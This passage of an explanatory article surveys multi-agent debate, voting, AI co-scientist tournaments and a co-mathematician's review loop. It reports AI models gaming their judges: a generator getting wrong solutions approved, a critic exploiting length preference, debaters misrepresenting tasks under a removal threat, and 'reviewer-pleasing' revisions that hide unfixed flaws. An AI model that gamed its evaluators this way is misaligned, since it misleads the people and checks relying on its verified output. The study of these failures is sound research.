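The baseline generator learned to get the judge to approve wrong solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a generator trained directly on the answer key. Accuracy also held up after the peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a designer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

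In early experiments, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer criticisms and winning almost every debate. Limiting criticisms to 150 words restored the balance but also prevented longer explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably exploit the judge by default unless the designer restricts them. They describe concurrent work on easier problems in which the generator became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

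The baseline had no critic, so these results show that an opponent can be better than no second module, but not that it is better than a partner. A fairer comparison would reward one critic for winning and another for helping the judge reach the right verdict. The second reward would need true labels, at least in training. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to critique with true labels was possible but slow, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and hard to persuade.

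### Debate against a simple vote

Most other experiments on debate involve no training. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Because these debaters are peers who may come to agree, the experiments test the effect of discussion rather than opposition. The natural comparison is a vote on independent answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic questions and common sense. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

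| Experiment | One model alone | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

The table shows the best of the nine debate settings from Choi and colleagues. Voting scored higher with five answers per question than these debates did with 15. But voting's lead on Qwen2.5-7B came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate in the table scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the same debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. On Llama3.1-8B, voting stayed ahead even without arithmetic.

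Ferreira and colleagues compared debate, in which three debaters answered three times each, with a vote over nine independent answers. The small overall difference came from common-sense questions, where voting led by 2.3 points. Although the number of answers was the same, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the debaters had to reread each other's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. A setup error initially made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, because long transcripts exceeded the models' context windows.

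Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which debate changes opinions but doesn't improve them on average. Suppose a debater's belief is 6 parts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of a peer with the same belief and adds one part for whichever answer the peer gives. Its belief in the right answer rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4. The average is

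$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11}+0.4\times\frac{6}{11}=0.6$$

exactly where it started. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent debaters who are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time. If discussion led all five to agree without raising their average accuracy, the group would be right only 60% of the time.

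The model does not account for debaters recognising a good argument, which they sometimes do in practice. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, corrections outnumbered harmful changes, and teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong first-round majorities. Even so, these mixed teams scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as debate for the same number of generated tokens, although debate beat a single model that had more room to reason. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate helped slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reported one of the worst results. Copies of Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% on hard arithmetic problems after debating, compared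 with 24.7% when the model answered once and 48.3% when it revised its work alone.

### Prompting debaters to win or to help

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared opponents and partners more directly. Pairs of models had to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In one version, the prompts told them to defend opposite verdicts. In another, they sought agreement, and in a third, they were told to add missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points. The F2 scores below are averaged over ten runs and give more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair was also the judge in versions that had one.

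| Pair | Better model alone | Opponents | Seeking agreement | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Opponents did much worse than the better model alone in every pair. They misrepresented the requirements of the task and made overconfident claims to the judge. Debaters who sought agreement tended to repeat each other, and the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct verdict. Partners did best of the three groups, but a weak partner could hold back a strong model, as happened with GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small. Working as partners, GPT-4o mini and Llama beat repeated sampling from either model while using a similar number of tokens.

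The partners had other advantages besides their instructions. A program checked their quotations word for word, they had to look for flaws in their own claims, and they skipped the debate if they agreed at the start. Letting opponents skip the debate when they agreed improved their scores, but the partners still scored higher. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for the whole collaborative procedure than for cooperation by itself.

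Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that partners do at least as well as opponents, but its definitions favour the partners. It compares the partners' best equilibrium with the opponents' worst, and opponents can always reach an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from their messages. It also defines the partners' reward as the information they provide about the right answer. The proof shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee useful arguments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found competitive debate informative. Ferreira and colleagues note that competitive debate succeeded most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

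### Threatening the loser

Stronger competitive instructions can make matters worse. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4 propose answers over several rounds. In the competitive version, the prompt told each model that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In a third version, a fair judge also commented on the proposals after each round. Accuracy and factuality are on a scale from 0 to 1:

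| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat made the models exaggerate the value of their proposals, use inflammatory language and attack each other. A language model scored this behaviour, and the average score rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on the research questions but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on the search questions, which had definite answers. The models also drifted off topic more often on the search questions and essays, but less often on the research questions.

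The experiment can't separate the effects of contest and threat because the prompt introduced both together. It also changed no weights, so it provides little evidence about Kenton and colleagues' critic, which learned from rewards. In addition, the four models all did the same job, whereas a critic's job is to test an answer it didn't write.

The fair judge made the models less aggressive on all three tasks and partly restored factuality on the two open-ended ones. On the search questions, however, it lowered accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10 with four models and from 0.23 to 0.10 with ten. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

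## A research assistant in which modules cooperate and hypotheses compete

A designer can let answers compete while the modules that write and judge them all work for the same user, unlike in a debate, where a module defends its answer against an opponent that does better if the answer fails. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues introduced in February 2025, uses this design for scientific hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with experiments to test them.

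Every module is Google's Gemini model with a prompt that assigns it a role. Google's team did not train the modules for these roles, so no module receives a reward.

### One hypothesis from proposal to final list

A supervising module divides the work among six others:

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion among scientists |
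| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses two at a time and rates them |
| Evolution | Writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending existing ones |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Summarises the points that recur in reviews and comparisons, and writes the final overview |

Suppose the generation module proposes treating leukaemia with a drug that blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells survive a build-up of misfolded proteins. The reflection module, which Google DeepMind (2026) likens to a peer reviewer, breaks the hypothesis into the assumptions that leukaemia cells depend on the protein, that the drug blocks it, and that patients can tolerate the dose. It checks these against published work and can reject the hypothesis if an essential one is false.

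If the hypothesis survives, it enters what Google DeepMind calls an "idea tournament", where the ranking module compares it with others. The ranking module uses the proximity module's groups to help choose opponents, because comparing two similar proposals can reveal a small but important difference. The evolution module might then write a version that adds a second drug. The original stays in the tournament and the new version is rated separately, so a bad revision can't displace it.

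Meanwhile, the meta-review module might detect that several hypotheses lost because they didn't address side effects. The system adds this observation to the other modules' prompts for the next round. When time runs out, the scientist receives the highest-rated hypotheses and an overview of the field.

In this tournament, a hypothesis can rise in rank only if another falls, but no module benefits from another's failure. The generation module is not penalized when its hypothesis is eliminated, and the reflection module receives no reward for finding a flaw. The design therefore mixes cooperation and competition in a looser sense than the text classifier with a complement predictor, where the selector lost reward when that predictor succeeded.

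The modules can adapt to each other even without rewards. Alice and Bob, the agents that checked each other's work, relaxed their rule without any change to their weights, after reading their own notes. The meta-review summaries could have a similar effect. If the ranking module favours hypotheses with long accounts of molecular mechanisms, this preference will probably appear in the summaries, and the generation module will start to supply such accounts whether or not they are right.

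### How the ratings work

For leading hypotheses, the ranking module simulates a scientific debate over several turns before it picks a winner. For the others, it makes a single comparison, which takes less compute. Comparing hypotheses in pairs forces the module to distinguish between them, which it might not do if it scored them one at a time. Singh and colleagues had their verifier read programs in pairs for the same reason.

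The ratings use the Elo system, which was designed for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the system expects A to win with probability

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets how far a single match can move a rating.

A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. When two new ones meet, each has an expected score of 0.5. With $K$ = 32, a common choice in chess, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1,216, and the loser drops to 1,184. If they meet again, the first winner has an estimated 55% chance of winning. A second win would add 14.5 points, and a loss would subtract 17.5. Upsets move the ratings further, so a hypothesis that beats one rated 400 points higher gains about 29 points.

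The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1,200 whatever the quality of the hypotheses. A rating therefore measures how a hypothesis compares with its rivals, not whether any of them is true.

In one of the main results, Google's team ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the top rating and the average of the ten highest both rose as the system spent longer on a goal. Better hypotheses would produce this pattern, but so would more matches. If coin tosses decided many matches among 100 equally good hypotheses, the ratings would spread out with a standard deviation of about 50 points, and the luckiest hypothesis would typically reach about 1,330. Google's team acknowledged that the ratings come from the system itself, not from an independent source of truth.

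### Whether higher ratings meant better answers

The team checked the ratings against known answers using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The system generated several answers to each question and rated them in a tournament. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

So the ratings are some evidence of correctness, at least where the judge knows enough to recognise a right answer. A new hypothesis about leukaemia is harder to judge, because nobody knows the answer and the judge may have little relevant evidence. A comparison with a simple majority vote over the same answers would also help, since voting often did as well as debate in other experiments.

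Human experts endorsed the co-scientist more modestly. Seven biomedical researchers supplied 15 research goals, and for 11 of them experts ranked the co-scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary language models. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the best possible. Random ordering would give each system an average of 2.5, so its lead was small. On scales from 1 to 5, the experts rated its proposals 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for likely impact.

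The laboratory results attracted the most attention. Specialists chose five existing drugs from the system's suggestions for leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. The system also suggested drugs that had not been proposed for this cancer before, and one of these, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells too.

Three out of five is encouraging, but with so few drugs the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The experiment also provides little evidence about the tournament, because human specialists made the final choice. And many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. To test the ratings, researchers could run the same experiment on high-rated and low-rated suggestions without telling the laboratory which were which.

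For liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), the system suggested targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at some of these targets reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one of these drugs, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, reduced one kind of change in the cells' chromatin (the material that packages DNA) by 91%. That figure measures a process involved in scarring and doesn't mean the disease improved by 91%.

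The third case tested the ranking more directly. A research group had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. These pieces build their own protein shells and then attach tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. Given the problem, the co-scientist proposed this mechanism and ranked it first. However, the researchers had supplied background on these pieces of DNA, and a single question isn't enough to tell how often the top hypothesis is right.

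The peer-reviewed account of the system appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. The system's developers stress that a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia (2026). Laboratory confirmation is still unusual for systems that propose ideas, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats the co-scientist as a rare example. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, is more reserved about the field as a whole, describing the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

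### What else can win a tournament

*Autonomous Research Agents* also identifies the method's main weakness, which is that debate scores, Elo tournaments and reviewing modules "all reduce to one model grading another". The tournament selects the hypotheses that the judge rates highest, and these are the best ones only to the extent that the judge's ratings follow merit.

Suppose a sound hypothesis deserves a rating 100 points above its rival, but the rival is written in a style that the judge rewards with 150 extra points. The rival will then win 57% of their matches. Holding more matches doesn't help, because the ratings converge on the wrong order.

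Adding more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem either. If hypotheses differ as much in their appeal to the judge as in their merit, and the two are unrelated, about half of the winner's lead over the average hypothesis will come from appeal. The winner of a larger tournament will tend to be better, but it will also suit the judge's tastes unusually well.

Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited its judge's preference for length, which shows how strong the effect of such a preference can be. That critic learned from rewards over many updates. The co-scientist selects among a limited number of hypotheses, and only the meta-review summaries steer new ones, so the pressure toward what its judge prefers should be weaker. A limit on length would be a simple precaution in either case.

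A simulated debate makes it especially hard to tell a good hypothesis from a persuasively written one. A real scientist who defends a hypothesis can present data that the judge hasn't seen. When one model simulates both sides, both share the gaps in its knowledge, so a plausible but false mechanism may go unchallenged. Kenton and colleagues' baseline generator, which also faced no real opponent, learned to get wrong solutions approved.

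Another problem is that near-copies can make the scientist's options look more independent than they are. The evolution module builds on existing hypotheses, so a top-ranked hypothesis can soon have several variants that rest on the same assumption. If the judge ranks one highly, it will probably rank the others highly too. Suppose five of the ten hypotheses on the final list require leukaemia cells to depend on IRE1α. If the cells don't depend on it, that one mistake invalidates half the list.

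The proximity module is meant to keep versions of the same idea from crowding the final list, but it groups texts by similarity and may miss hypotheses that express the same idea in different words. RLAC's frozen critic narrowed in a similar way. The co-scientist's weights are also frozen, and its main source of variety is the changing text in its prompts. A designer could check for crowding by having specialists count the distinct ideas on the final list.

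The modules may also all share the same error. If Gemini has wrongly learned from the literature that a certain protein is harmless, the generation module may propose hypotheses based on that assumption, the reflection module may confirm it, and the ranking module may rank those hypotheses highly. Six prompts to the same model don't provide six independent sources of knowledge. Searching the web can help when the error is in the model's memory, but not when the published papers are wrong.

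Dash and colleagues' experiments support this concern, because a frozen copy of the generator was a much less useful verifier than a stronger, separate model. They didn't try an equally capable verifier from a different model family, so the advantage may have come from strength rather than independence. To test a tournament for the same problem, researchers could run the same matches with judges from several companies and see whether the ranking changes.

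### A mathematics assistant whose reviewers must all agree

A later Google system, described by Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) in *AI co-mathematician*, gives the reviewing role more power. The user first agrees on a set of goals with a coordinating module, which assigns each goal to a workstream with its own coordinator. That coordinator can call on other modules to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. As with the co-scientist, the roles come from prompts to standard Gemini models, without special training.

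The co-scientist's judge only has to decide which of two hypotheses is better, whereas the co-mathematician's reviewers decide whether a piece of work is good enough to count as finished. A coding module can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts both the code and the expected answers in the tests. Several reviewers then check the logic, references, computed results and style of each workstream's report, and they review every new draft until all of them approve. If a coordinator can't satisfy them, it can give up, and the user sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved problems.

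On one combinatorics problem, these reviewers found several logical mistakes in the theoretical part of the solution, and the system corrected them before answering. The reviewers get no reward for rejecting work, so they have no incentive to invent objections, unlike a critic in a zero-sum debate.

But because the report needs approval, the module that writes it sometimes keeps revising a flawed argument it can't repair until the reviewers can no longer detect the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say that it is relatively rare. They add that people can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

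Repeated review can produce this result without any intent to deceive. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 2.7% of reviews. If the module rewrites the argument ten times without fixing the flaw, and each version gives the reviewers a fresh chance to miss it, the chance that at least one version passes rises to about 24%. Reviewers built on the same model will probably tend to miss the same flaws. If all three always missed the flaw together, the chance would be 30% after one round and 97% after ten.

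The reviewers can also fail to agree. Zheng and colleagues describe endless cycles of revision and rejection, known informally as a "death spiral", in which the reasoning gets steadily worse. The option to give up limits the damage but doesn't settle which side was right. Users learned to recognise this state and to trust the output less. A limit on the number of revisions would reduce both problems, but some arguments that another draft would have fixed would be abandoned.

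In the system's best-documented success, a person had to settle such a disagreement. The mathematician Marc Lackenby asked the system about an open problem on finite groups. A group can be defined by a list of equations, and the question was whether every finite group has a finite list in which removing any one equation makes the group infinite. The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it.

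A search found two lists that lacked this property, but the coordinator recognised that they didn't disprove the claim, because the same groups might have other lists that worked. A reviewer then noticed a method that could prove the claim, and the workstream switched to trying to prove it. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read the criticism and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote out a complete proof, which he extended, and a final review found two minor issues.

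The reviewers contributed both an idea and a correct objection, which a module that only accepted or rejected work could not have done. A tournament that discarded flawed proofs would have lost the important one. Lackenby found that proof useful because he could see both the argument and the objection, and knew the field well enough to judge them.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. This was the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is based on, scored 19%. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the developers couldn't see them.

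Reviewing was one of several differences between the two systems. The co-mathematician could also search the literature, run parallel workstreams and work on a problem for up to 48 hours, with no limit on the number of calls to the model. Testing it without reviewers but with the same budget would show what the reviewers added. The answer key was also unreliable. A corrected edition followed in June 2026, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that errors were found in 42% of the problems across all four tiers during the revision.

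Most users' problems have no known answer to check against. The system's reviewers accepted its proofs of two conjectures for another early user, Gergely Bérczi, but mathematicians were still checking the proofs in detail when Zheng and colleagues published their account. The system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. The output's polished typesetting adds to the difficulty, since mathematicians tend to associate it with careful reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore label the output a "working document" and add margin notes that show where claims came from and which passages the reviewers disputed.
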